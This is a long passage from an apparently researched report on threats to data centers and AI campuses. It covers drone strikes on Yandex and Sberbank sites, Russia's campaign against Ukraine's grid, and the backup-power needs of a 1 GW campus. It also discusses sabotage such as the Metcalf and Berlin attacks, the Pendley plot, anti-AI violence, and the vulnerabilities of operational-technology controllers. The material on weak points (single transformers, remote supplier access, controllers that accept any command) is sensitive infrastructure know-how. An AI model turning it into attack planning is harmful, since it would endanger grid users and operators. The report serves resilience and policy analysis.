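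The first strike did limited harm to ordinary users. On 8 October the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of normal (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Yandex said its main consumer services were still working, though companies that rented its servers had trouble. A monitoring service logged 58,268 complaints in a day.

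The disruption became much worse once all three sites were down. People could not pay with Yandex's payment service or open photographs stored on Yandex Disk, and drivers could not reach passengers through its taxi app. The Dodo pizza chain lost its website and app and could not take orders in its restaurants. Arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. A source familiar with Yandex's systems had told The Bell, a Russian business publication, that the company could cope with losing one data center, would have serious problems if it lost two, and might lose its core services if it lost three. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* relays this account.

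### Recovery and lost data

Yandex restored its key services by the end of October, about three weeks after the first strike. Its engineers dealt with payments and transfers before loan products and transaction histories, according to Vedomosti's summary of an account the company gave on 2 December. Taxi drivers began taking orders by telephone and receiving addresses by text message.

The company also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job it said normally takes months. It could do this partly because it had already bought reserve equipment. In its quarterly results, which CNews reported in October, Yandex said this equipment also meant it would not need to increase its capital spending, but it withdrew its revenue and profit forecasts for 2026.

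By 23 October Yandex had restored access to about 90% of its cloud customers' data, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *«Яндекс» признал потерю 2,8% данных Yandex Cloud после атак на дата-центры*. By 10 November the figure was 97.16%, and the company said the other 2.84% was permanently lost. That is a share of the affected data, though some headlines reported it as a share of customers, so a few customers may have lost everything while most lost nothing.

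The survival of a customer's data depended largely on whether a copy existed elsewhere. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data, according to the company's statement in Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Yandex has since turned on backups by default for new virtual machines. On Yandex Disk, which kept copies of files at several sites, users had regained access to 99.99% of their data by 30 November, and Yandex had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was lost. Recovery still took weeks, because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then reconstruct damaged fragments.

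Restoring services took three weeks, but rebuilding the sites takes much longer. Yandex moved work to other buildings, and the security researcher Oleg Shakirov noted in October that two of its data centers were still offline. Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months, while the Associated Press reported that most experts expected months, if not years. Mikhail Klimarev, the head of a Russian internet freedom group, was not sure that Yandex could do it "in half a year, a year, or even at all". The longer estimates assume that many chips need replacing, and most were made before Yandex said that its supercomputers were intact.

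### Why sanctions make chips slow to replace

An American company that lost a hall of processors could order new ones from the manufacturer, though it would have to wait its turn. Western sanctions bar Russian companies from ordering advanced AI chips this way. They have to find an intermediary willing to risk penalties, then pay extra for delivery by an indirect route. Klimarev described this process to Reuters and said it could take a long time. The worldwide shortage of high-end chips adds to the delay, because an intermediary can easily find other buyers.

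Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, and Sberbank has been negotiating to buy some. But most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which does not run on other companies' processors. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, said in June that Nvidia's control of this software was an even greater problem than the shortage of chips. A developer that lost a set of A100s and bought Chinese replacements would have to adapt its software before resuming training at full speed.

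Recovering from the same physical damage therefore takes longer under sanctions. If a fire ruined a thousand GPUs, an American developer might be delayed until it found a spare cluster, while a Russian one might first have to build a supply route. Sanctions also gave Yandex a strong incentive to salvage and move five-year-old machines that a company with access to newer chips might have written off.

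### How well MiroHost, Yandex and Sberbank had prepared

MiroHost lost its Kyiv data center completely, but only about one in twenty customers felt the effects, according to Olshansky. The company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, which Russia was not bombing, to take over from its Ukrainian equipment. Olshansky told Stokel-Walker (2026), who covered the strikes for Scientific American, that this had meant roughly doubling the company's available capacity. Engineers would call this close to 2N redundancy. The recovery may have been less smooth than Olshansky's figure suggests, since shortly after the attack the company could not say when it would restore its services.

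According to *Russia continues attacking data centres* (Censor.NET, 2026), another Ukrainian company, Datagroup, said that all its services kept running from backup sites after a strike on 25 September. Frolenkov said that smaller providers often can't afford a second set of equipment, so they are more vulnerable when a strike destroys the first.

Yandex had rehearsed losing one data center but not three at once, and Ukraine's strikes exceeded what it had planned for within four days. Its drills were therefore of limited use. Similarly, AWS customers who had prepared to lose one zone in the UAE could run short of capacity when two failed.

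The two countries' data storage policies also affected how exposed their data was to attack. Ukraine had moved critical data to servers in allied European countries, where Russia was unlikely to attack it. Russia requires companies to store data at home, so Yandex's reserves were within range of the same drones. Since the strikes, Russian companies have started to reserve capacity abroad, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Російський "Яндекс" безповоротно втратив дані 3% клієнтів після атак дронів*.

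Sberbank reported the best result of the three, saying that the attack on Balakovo had not disrupted any of its services. Alexander Kots, a pro-war Russian blogger, cited this as an example of what owners can do to protect their property. His remark was pointed because a recent decree allows the state to take over poorly protected sites. However, the result is hard to attribute to preparation. Sberbank has not said how badly the drones damaged the building. The supercomputer planned for Balakovo was not yet in operation, and Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer was in Moscow. If few live services depended on the site, even severe damage would have caused little disruption. Sberbank also faced a milder test than Yandex, with one strike rather than three.

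MiroHost is therefore better evidence for the value of spare capacity, since there is little doubt that its data center was destroyed. But web hosting is much easier to duplicate than AI training. A web host can rent ordinary servers in Slovakia by the month, while Yandex would have needed a second set of supercomputers when sanctions had already kept it from upgrading the ones it had.

### Did the strikes set Russian AI back by years?

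Meduza's headline for its version of the T-invariant interviews suggested that the strikes "could" set back Russian AI by years. UA.News then reported that they had. Klimarev likewise told the Associated Press that the attacks had put Russia far behind in the AI race.

To judge the claim, it helps to separate how long the strikes will delay Russian developers from how far they already lagged behind the United States and China. Estimates of that lag conflict. Sberbank puts it at six to nine months, while the Associated Press, in the same article that quotes Klimarev, says Russia was already years behind. Sberbank, which builds one of Russia's two leading language models, has an interest in the lower figure.

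Under either estimate of the lag, Russia's position in AI probably did not depend mainly on the three supercomputers. If Russian developers were only six to nine months behind, they can't have got there mainly on three machines from 2021 that together cost a small fraction of the price of one American data hall. They must have had other computing power, or other ways of catching up, and these would have survived the strikes. If Russia was years behind, the three machines were not keeping it near the frontier, so losing them could hurt Yandex but would change little in the competition between the leading countries.

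The likely delay depends on what happened to the hardware. Yandex says the machines in Sasovo were out of use from 8 October until at least 26 October, when it was still setting them up elsewhere. That implies a delay of several weeks, or perhaps a few months if the work went slowly. If soot got into the servers but the chips survived, cleaning them would take up to six months by the specialists' estimate. The delay would last years only if most of the chips were destroyed and Yandex could neither replace them nor train its models elsewhere. Yandex denies that most of the chips were destroyed, and it is doubtful that the company would have no alternative, since it could try to rent computing power in China.

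Yandex also trains models on ordinary servers. Valery Stromov, who heads its voice assistant business, told Forbes in September that an automatic system assigns servers to AI training at night, when fewer people use the company's services. The strikes may have slowed this work even if all three supercomputers survived. Yandex lost a large share of its capacity just when customers across Russia were looking for another 150 to 200 MW, and it put payments first. Fewer servers would then be free for training at night. Such a delay would be hard to see from outside, because Yandex could still release new models, only later or smaller than planned.

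## The campaign against Ukraine's power grid

Russia had been attacking Ukraine's electricity supply for almost four years when it began striking Kyiv's data centers in September 2026. In the first mass attack, on 10 October 2022, Russia fired 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones at cities across the country and damaged 11 important energy facilities by late morning, according to *Four Years of Energy Warfare*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN. By June 2026 Russia had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on energy facilities, according to a deputy energy minister's count reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine needs 6.2 GW of power restored before winter*.

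Ukraine has no AI campus on the scale of the largest American ones, but its experience is a guide to what a large power user would face if an enemy attacked the electricity supply instead of the data center itself, usually with missiles and drones and less often through computer intrusions.

### Generating capacity lost and restored

The International Energy Agency, in *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025), estimates that before the invasion Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of dispatchable capacity, meaning plants that operators can turn up or down as needed. It lost 19 GW in the first year, partly because Russian troops occupied power plants, including a 6 GW nuclear plant. By mid-2024 only 12 GW remained.

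Since then, Ukraine has added capacity through repairs in the warmer months and lost it to attacks in winter. In October 2025 the government expected to have 17.6 GW for the coming winter. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) estimates that only 10.5 to 12 GW of conventional capacity was working that winter, against a peak demand of about 18 GW. *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine ahead of winter* (Fakti.bg) gives an expected 19.6 GW for the winter of 2026–27, about half the prewar level. These estimates do not all count the same plants, so small differences between them mean little.

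The targets also changed. In the first winter Russia mostly hit high-voltage substations, which route power between regions and change its voltage. Stubbe and colleagues believe Russia wanted to disrupt the grid without destroying it, so that it could restore power quickly after occupying the country. In 2024 Russia turned to power plants. According to a UN report summarized by DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, there were nine waves of attacks between March and August of that year. They destroyed about 9 GW of capacity and put 73% of the country's thermal generating units out of action.

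In the winter of 2025–26 Russia concentrated its attacks on large cities and their heating. The UN human rights office counted at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on central heating (Global Issues, *UN details humanitarian toll of strikes on Ukrainian power industry*, 2026). In autumn 2026 Russia added daytime attacks and hit the railways that carry coal to power plants (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine’s energy grid this winter*). On 3 November, in the year's largest attack on the energy system, Russia launched 365 drones and missiles and stopped generation at three DTEK plants (Culverwell, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*, 2026).

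### How long the power was off

Damage to substations and damage to power plants cause different kinds of outage. According to the UN human rights office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026), hits on the grid caused emergency outages, while the loss of power plants left a lasting shortage that the authorities managed with scheduled cuts. A data center operator can save a checkpoint and fill the fuel tanks before a scheduled cut, but gets no such warning of an emergency outage.

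In mid-January 2026 about 70% of Kyiv's residents had no electricity, and blackouts in many cities could last more than 24 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Putin is weaponizing winter as Russia tries to freeze Ukraine into submission*. In the regions covered by Stubbe and colleagues' survey data, outages averaged almost 12 hours on 8 February but less than two hours a day by early March. Parts of the country again had all-day blackouts on 13 November (Zoria, *Ukraine’s grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*, 2026).

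Users can lose power even when the country generates enough. According to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*, President Zelensky said on 7 November that Ukraine was producing more electricity than it consumed, but that damage to substations and lines was causing serious shortages in Kyiv and several other regions. Consumption was presumably low partly because many people had no power. Even so, spare generation would not have helped a large user cut off from it by a broken substation.

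A large user may also lose power because the authorities give others priority. On 3 November the grid operator, Ukrenergo, said it would reconnect critical infrastructure first, according to UNN's *Russia is carrying out one of the largest attacks* (2026). UNN's *Russia attacked energy infrastructure in six regions* reports that on 30 November industry faced limits on how much power it could draw.

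An AI campus would be an obvious candidate for such limits, and could lose its supply even if its own connection were undamaged. In January 2026 Ukraine had 11 GW of available generation against demand of 18 GW, according to the Razumkov Centre's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in February 2026* (2026). A campus drawing 1 GW would have taken an eleventh of the available power while hundreds of thousands of people had no heating at temperatures below −20°C.

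The think tank DiXi Group expects further power shortages through March 2027. In its mildest scenario, reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*, the deficit peaks at 2.57 GW and there is some shortage in 8% of hours. If attacks intensify, the deficit peaks at 5.67 GW and there are shortages in 68% of hours. Neither scenario accounts for damaged substations, so outages could be worse in some cities.

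### What kept the grid working

Ukraine avoided a collapse of the whole system largely because repair crews worked quickly. Stubbe and colleagues report that crews often restored transmission equipment within hours or days, using stored spares and improvised repairs. More than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. Power plants took longer to repair, but *Lessons from last winter*, by the research group Green Deal Ukraїna, reports that repairs returned about 1.4 GW to service between December 2025 and January 2026.

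Electricity imports also helped after Ukraine connected its grid to Europe's in March 2022. When the authorities raised the cap on wholesale electricity prices in January 2026, selling to Ukraine became worthwhile for foreign suppliers, and average imports rose from 775 MW to more than 1,700 MW. But the import limit for Ukraine and Moldova together was 2,450 MW, about a third of Ukraine's 7 GW shortfall that month. Bottlenecks inside the country also kept some of the imported power from reaching the east.

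Physical protection reduced the damage, especially to large transformers, but structures that stop a drone may not stop a ballistic missile. The military gave the most important substations priority for air defense. Stubbe and colleagues estimate that a partly underground substation would cost about three times as much to build as an ordinary one.

Evidence on small, dispersed power plants is more mixed. The part of Kyiv with many small boiler houses coped better than the part that depended on large heating plants. In Zaporizhzhia, 12.5 MW of small generators let the city's large boiler plants run independently of the grid. However, the Ukrainian news site Focus, summarizing an article in Foreign Policy, reports that Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of Ukrenergo, calls the national program for dispersed generation a virtual failure. Both accounts may be right, since the small plants seem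 to work well but Ukraine has too few of them.

### What takes longest to replace

Large power plants have recovered least. The Razumkov Centre reports that attacks destroyed up to 90% of thermal generation and more than 40% of hydropower capacity. The thermal figure must include some plants that have since been repaired, because several were still running in November 2026. Repairs can be short-lived. According to the IEA, Russia destroyed the Trypilska thermal plant in spring 2024, and 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025, soon after it reopened.

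In June 2026, Ukraine's deputy energy minister said that Russia had damaged 9 GW of capacity since the previous heating season began and that Ukraine planned to restore 6.2 GW before winter. Even if the plan succeeded, almost a third of the damaged capacity would still be out of service.

Large transformers and gas turbines are hard to replace because few factories make them and buyers worldwide are competing for them. In 2025 the expected wait for a large transformer was commonly two to four years, while waits for large gas turbines ranged from about three years to as many as seven. Stubbe and colleagues consider spare parts for high-voltage transformers and switchgear (the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits) one of the main bottlenecks in Ukraine's response, and they recommend that Ukraine expand its own production.

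Crews could complete repairs within days, despite the long waits for new transformers, because they usually did not have to order one. They could repair the old transformer, install a spare or send power by another route. An AI campus that lost its main transformer might be able to do the same, but if it had no spare and no other connection, it could wait years for power even if its chips were undamaged.

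Skilled workers are also scarce. People interviewed for another Green Deal Ukraїna report estimated a staff shortage of 25–30% at critical infrastructure sites, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ станом на лютий 2026р здійснила майже 5,8 тис. атак на енергосистему*.

### Seventy-two hours without the grid

Small electricity users can get through long outages with modest equipment. On 14 January 2026, a water utility in Mykolaiv used solar panels and a 205-kilowatt-hour battery to keep pumps running through a blackout of about 12 hours. The pumps' average demand that month, calculated from Stubbe and colleagues' figures, was only about 8 kilowatts, so a full battery could have run them for about a day without sun. Ukrainian mobile operators have also used batteries and generators to keep masts working for hours at a time, and a mast typically needs only a few kilowatts.

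Backup power is much harder to provide at the scale of a data center. The table compares what a 5 MW data center and a 1 GW AI campus would need to run at full load for 72 hours. Both figures are the site's total demand, including cooling. The estimates assume 3 MW generators that burn 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, tanker trucks that carry 30,000 liters, and batteries that lose no energy.

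| Needed for 72 hours | 5 MW data center | 1 GW AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 360 MWh | 72,000 MWh |
| Generators, without spares | 2 | 334 |
| Diesel | 97,200 liters | 19.4 million liters |
| Tanker loads | 4 | 648 |
| Battery systems of 400 MWh | 0.9 | 180 |

The last row uses DTEK's storage system as its unit, which the IEA describes as six installations across Ukraine that can together supply 600,000 homes for two hours. Even the small data center would need almost all of that storage to last three days.

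Diesel is practical for the small site, which needs four deliveries. The campus would need nine deliveries an hour, day and night, and 540 in total even if its tanks held 12 hours of fuel at the start. Trucks might have to use damaged roads, and hospitals and water utilities would want the same fuel.

The main difficulty is obtaining and maintaining hundreds of engines and moving so much fuel at short notice, rather than the price. The campus would spend about $39 million on diesel at an assumed $2 a liter. It would earn $123–247 million over the same three days, based on revenue figures from Crusoe's chief executive. The cost per megawatt is also the same at both sites.

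Unlike a hospital, an AI developer can save fuel by stopping work. If the campus saved a checkpoint, halted the training run and kept a fiftieth of its normal load for storage, controls and pumps, it would need only 13 tanker loads for the 72 hours. This would protect the equipment and the saved work, but training would fall three days behind, and repeated blackouts over a winter would add to the delay.

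### Generating power on site

A campus could instead build its own power plant. Some developers already have, because a new grid connection can take years. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, installed gas turbines to supply its Colossus data centers around Memphis. An on-site plant would protect a campus from damage to transmission lines and from official limits on how much power it could draw from the grid.

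However, the plant would also be a target, and Ukraine's experience suggests that power plants are harder to repair than the grid. A strike on the plant might also damage the data halls next to it. In Bahrain, a drone that exploded near an Amazon site cut power to a whole availability zone.

A gas plant large enough for a 1 GW campus would normally need a pipeline, so its operator would depend on the gas network instead of the electricity grid. Attacks also cut Ukraine's gas production by 40% in early 2025, and after it had recovered, another attack in October took almost 60% offline. Underground storage and imports reduced the effect on users, so gas supply may still be more dependable than a badly damaged grid.

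Dividing the plant into many small generators would help the campus survive the loss of one. But Kudrytskyi favors small plants because a dispersed network would be much harder for an enemy to locate and destroy. Generators on one campus would lack that protection because they would all stand in the same place, and they might also share a fuel line and switchgear.

On-site generation is therefore most useful in addition to a grid connection. If either source can carry the whole load, the campus keeps running when it loses one. A developer that builds a plant to replace the grid connection gives up the many power plants and repair crews of a national grid and relies on one plant beside its servers.

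### Why a campus is not a small national grid

A national grid can lose many of its parts and still deliver some power. Ukraine's grid went through hundreds of attacks in the winter of 2025–26 without collapsing completely because operators could ration electricity, import it and route it around damage. A training campus has few connections and cannot route power around the loss of all of them. It is more like a Kyiv district of 260,000 people that depends on one high-voltage substation and one power and heating plant. Stubbe and colleagues cite the district as an example of a place that was especially hard to keep supplied.

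The small number of connections also makes a campus easier to protect. Ukraine has to divide its air defenses among cities, power plants and substations across a large country, while a campus covers a few square kilometers. But even good defenses let some attacks through. Ukraine's air force says it shoots down 85–90% of jet-powered drones in concentrated attacks, and as few as 50–60% in bad weather or when the drones come from several directions.

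Repairs might go faster at a data center campus in a country that was otherwise at peace. Ukrainian crews have to stop work during air-raid alerts and sometimes come under fire at sites Russia has already hit. After a single attack, a campus operator could work without interruption and perhaps borrow a transformer from a utility. That advantage would shrink if the attacks continued, or if the utility needed its spare transformers to restore power to homes.

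## Sabotage in peacetime

In peacetime, attackers rarely have missiles and usually want to stay anonymous, so the physical attacks most relevant to data centers have been small, such as gunfire at a substation or a fire on a cable bridge. Domestic extremists carried out some of them. European governments attribute others to people hired by Russia, and two of the best-known American cases remain unsolved.

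### Gunfire at Metcalf and Moore County

On 16 April 2013, gunfire disabled 17 large transformers at Metcalf, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation near San Jose, California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2013) puts the damage at $15.4 million but lists no customer outages. PG&E rerouted electricity during the 27 days repairs took, according to VOA (2014).

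The police never arrested anyone, according to Marketplace's *Are utility companies — and the government — ready for the next attack* (2023). The number of attackers is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Sophisticated but low-tech power grid attack baffles authorities* (2014) describes two or more. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, though, the FBI thought a disgruntled former employee was the most likely culprit, because no terrorist group had claimed the attack and nothing pointed to a political motive.

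On 3 December 2022, somebody shot at two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina. More than 45,000 homes and businesses lost power, and the county was under curfew the next night, as de la Canal (2022) reported in *Schools will stay closed today after gunfire knocked out power*. Duke finished its repairs on 7 December, according to WYSU's *Duke Energy says it has completed repairs on N.C. power equipment* (2022). One woman died after the outage affected her oxygen treatment.

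Investigators told WFAE (2022) that the attackers seemed to know grid equipment well. But three years later the police had no new leads, despite a reward of up to $100,000, according to *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later* (George, 2025).

The damage at Metcalf took almost seven times as long to repair as the damage in Moore County, but the Moore County attack harmed electricity users far more because users there had no other source of supply. Duke has since added monitoring and started building another substation in the area so that a single failure does not cut off thousands of people (*Mystery lingers after Moore County substation attack*, Transformers Magazine). North Carolina also increased the penalties for attacking energy facilities, though this is unlikely to deter someone who expects to escape.

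### Arson against Berlin's power supply

On 3 January 2026 arsonists set fire to high-voltage cables on a bridge over a canal in southwest Berlin. About 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses lost power, according to DW (2026). The blackout affected more than 100,000 people and was the city's longest since the Second World War, according to RTÉ's *Power back on in Berlin after longest blackout since WWII* (2026).

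By 6 January the grid operator had restored power to all 74 affected care facilities, but about 24,700 households were still without it. Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026) gave 8 January as the expected date for reconnecting everyone. A temporary repair allowed the company to finish a day earlier.

A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility. The authorities judged its statement authentic, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. But a few days later a group using the same name disowned the attack, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 arson attack on the Berlin power grid*. Several groups seem to use the name, so the claim may identify only a movement, not the people who lit the fire. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation.

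German intelligence says that Volcano Groups have attacked infrastructure in and around Berlin since 2011. Euronews (2026) reports that a 2024 attack on a pylon temporarily halted production at a Tesla factory. A data center could lose power in the same way, and its guards can do little to protect pylons outside its fence. The guards can also do little about a drone above the site. Stokel-Walker explains that aviation law usually forbids them to jam it or shoot it down without official permission.

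The Berlin group said its target was the fossil fuel industry and apologized to the area's less affluent residents. An attack on a data center's power supply could likewise cut off homes and care facilities that share the same lines.

### The failed plot against an Amazon data center

Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, he told a confidential source about the plan in January 2021. The source later introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. The FBI arrested Pendley on 8 April, after he picked up inert devices. He pleaded guilty in June and received a 10-year sentence that October.

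Pendley believed that the data center served the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies. He wanted to provoke what he called "the oligarchy" into a reaction that would turn Americans against their government. The motives he described did not involve AI.

Pendley also hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet", far more than one explosion could have done. Even after Iran struck several Amazon sites in the Gulf, customers could move their work to other regions. Pendley's plan could have killed people and destroyed a lot of equipment, but it would not have stopped Amazon's cloud business.

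### Violence and threats over AI

More recent violence in the United States has targeted people rather than data centers. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. Police called the shooting isolated, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026).

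Less than a week later, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, as he tried to break into the company's headquarters. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that he was carrying a list of AI leaders to kill and a description of the threat AI posed to humanity. His alleged motive was fear of AI, whereas the Indianapolis note was about data centers.

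Minor officials have also been threatened. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026), a thinly sourced article, reports that a township treasurer in Michigan resigned after death threats over a proposed data center. In September 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that vandals had left graffiti at the lab calling on people to "burn the data centers".

Intimidation of this kind can't interrupt a training run already under way. It could delay the next site if officials became afraid to approve it, although a project can also fail because most residents don't want it.

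### Lawful opposition

Seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center near their homes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Their common complaints are higher electricity prices, water use and noise. Most opponents object by speaking at meetings, demonstrating or voting. In November 2026, voters across the United States approved local limits and moratoria on data centers, and European campaigners planned two days of protest, according to DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe*.

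Arrests at public meetings are a poor measure of violence. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) covers both arrests of residents and threats against officials, which are very different. In one case, police arrested someone who had exceeded the speaking time by a few seconds.

American police have begun to watch opponents of AI data centers as a possible source of violence. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that police search social media for posts against the data centers. Leaked documents obtained by Wired show federal and local agencies assessing "anti-tech extremism". Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, objects that such documents treat protest, or even strong opinions, as a precursor to violence.

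An opinion that most Americans share is also of no practical help to police looking for the very few people who might shoot at a house. Abrams recommends concentrating on signs of violent intent and answering the public's concerns about AI separately. The FBI stopped Pendley because he had described a plan to bomb a building, which is a much more useful warning than a complaint about a data center's water use.

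### Europe's sabotage cases and the evidence against Russia

A state can commit sabotage through proxies, people who act for it but don't officially belong to it. Poland's intelligence minister, Tomasz Siemoniak, says Russia recruits "disposable agents" on platforms such as Telegram, according to The New Indian Express' *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia*. Some recruits say they didn't know they were working for Moscow. The state loses little if the police catch a proxy, who may be unable to identify whoever gave the order.

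The Associated Press has counted more than 210 incidents in Europe since February 2022 that Western officials link to Russia. Russia has repeatedly denied involvement (Reuters, *Three men face trial in Poland over alleged Russia‑linked arson attacks*, 2026). The evidence varies considerably from case to case.

The evidence of Russian involvement is relatively strong for a March 2024 fire at a London warehouse that held Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia* (Dazio and Burrows, 2026) reports that a British court found three men guilty of arson in 2025 and that prosecutors said Russian intelligence had directed the plot. The verdicts are stronger evidence of who took part than of who in Russia gave the orders.

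Polish prosecutors also said they had evidence linking a criminal group working for Russian intelligence to the fire that destroyed Warsaw's Marywilska 44 shopping center in May 2024. They linked the same group to a fire at an Ikea store in Lithuania. One suspect was born in 2006, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Poland accuses Ukrainians of involvement in Russian-ordered arson attacks across EU*. The investigators' formal finding carries more weight than a politician's remark but less than a court judgment.

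In July 2024, three parcels caught fire at logistics warehouses and airports in Poland, Germany and Britain. VSquare reports that Polish and Lithuanian prosecutors believe the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible. The attribution is stronger because prosecutors in two countries agree on it, but it is not a conviction.

In the case closest to an attack on a data center, arsonists in September 2026 set fire to a satellite ground station south of Warsaw that carried internet traffic to Ukraine and served Starlink. The fire affected the station's electrical system and backup generator, but the station kept working, according to Ekonomim's *Starlink istasyonunu yakıldı! İki Türk gözaltına alındı* (2026). German police arrested two Turkish citizens, and Turkish police later made 85 arrests, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*.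 Siemoniak said he had "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was behind the fire, but Poland had published few details at the time, so the attribution rested mainly on his word.

Attribution is weakest in a Polish indictment from August 2025, which covers a restaurant fire and two attacks on storage buildings. Prosecutors said the suspects acted for "foreign intelligence" but did not name a country (Notes from Poland, *Poland indicts gang accused of arson attacks on behalf of foreign intelligence*, 2025).

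### Why uncertain attribution weakens the threat of retaliation

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat is weaker if the attacker expects to go unidentified. Suppose a threatened cost of $100 million would deter a state that was certain it would be identified. If the state thought it had only a one-in-four chance of being identified, the threatened cost would have to be $400 million to have the same expected value. But a government that is unsure who attacked it is likely to respond more cautiously, which makes the larger threat less believable.

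Investigation also takes time. The Marywilska fire displaced about 1,400 small businesses. Poland announced the closure of a Russian consulate in response exactly one year later, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Poland ties Russian intelligence to 2024 Warsaw shopping center arson*. If Siemoniak is right about the ground station, closing the consulate did not stop the campaign.

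Arresting saboteurs doesn't solve the problem. The Record's *Poland says more than 30 suspects face trial over pro-Russian sabotage* reports that courts had convicted only one of the 32 suspected saboteurs in detention when Poland's prime minister announced that total. Even a conviction may not show who sponsored the attack. The Gaze's *32 suspected Russian agents arrested in Poland over sabotage plot* reports that a Czech court sentenced a Colombian man to eight years for an arson attack on a Prague bus depot. His link to Russia depends on what investigators can establish about the person who instructed him.

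Governments may know more than they publish, and they can expel diplomats without meeting a court's standard of proof. Military retaliation calls for stronger evidence, because a mistake could start a war. If an attack like the one on the Metcalf substation had hit an AI campus during a crisis with China, American leaders would have had to decide whether a foreign government or a former employee was responsible, and they might still not know more than a decade later.

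### How much damage a small attack can do

The outages in Moore County and Berlin each lasted about four days. In a similar outage, an AI campus that could not get enough generator fuel would lose only those days of training and the time needed to restart, if it had a recent checkpoint. The developer's other campuses could keep working. To stop them all, saboteurs would have to attack several places at nearly the same time. Every additional participant would increase the risk of discovery, and Pendley gave himself away by confiding in just one person.

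It is easier to embarrass an operator or a government. Western officials believe that Russia's campaign is partly meant to spread fear and use up investigators' time. The fire at the Polish ground station occupied police in at least three countries even though the station never stopped working.

Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* points out that a small attack could still be very expensive if it hit power or cooling equipment that is hard to replace. If a 1 GW campus had no power for 27 days, the time it took to repair the Metcalf substation, it would lose $1.1–2.2 billion in revenue at the rates Crusoe's chief executive gives. That is at least 70 times the cost of the damage at Metcalf. The campus would lose far more if it had to wait for a new transformer.

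But for that to happen, the saboteurs would have to damage the old transformer beyond repair. PG&E repaired its transformers in less than a month, and Berlin's engineers needed only a temporary fix to restore power. A campus with a single connection and no spare transformer would be much more vulnerable than either, but its operator could remove much of that risk in advance.

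## Cyberattacks on power, cooling and building controls

Someone who breaks into the computers that run a data center's pumps, breakers and chillers can sabotage it from another country, while the people who attacked the Metcalf substation and the Berlin cable bridge had to go there in person. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) that stores and processes data. No publicly documented intrusion has stopped an AI data center this way, so the evidence comes from power companies, supermarkets and simulations.

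### How a data center's controls fit together

Small, rugged computers called controllers run the machinery directly. One might speed up a pump when a sensor shows that the water is too warm. Above the controllers, a building management system collects readings from the whole site, raises alarms and lets staff change settings such as the target temperature of a hall. A separate power monitoring system often does the same for breakers, batteries and generators.

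Staff may access these systems from ordinary office computers, and the companies that supply chillers or generators often connect from outside to diagnose faults. These connections save site visits but also give intruders possible ways in. Someone who breaks into a supplier's system may reach many of its customers at once.

Operational technology (OT) is usually older and less protected than the servers it supports. Operators replace servers every few years, while a chiller can run for twenty years with its original controller. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, points out that manufacturers design OT to run continuously, which makes updates difficult. To update some refrigeration systems, a technician has to carry a USB stick to each device, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. Many controllers also execute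 any correctly formatted command, because their designers assumed that nobody outside the plant could send one.

Independent safety devices limit what a false command can do. A breaker opens when the current is too high, a relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, and a processor shuts down when it overheats. An intruder can't switch off a mechanical or hard-wired device remotely, because it isn't controlled over the network. But many newer protective devices are themselves small computers on the same network as the equipment they protect.

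### The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016

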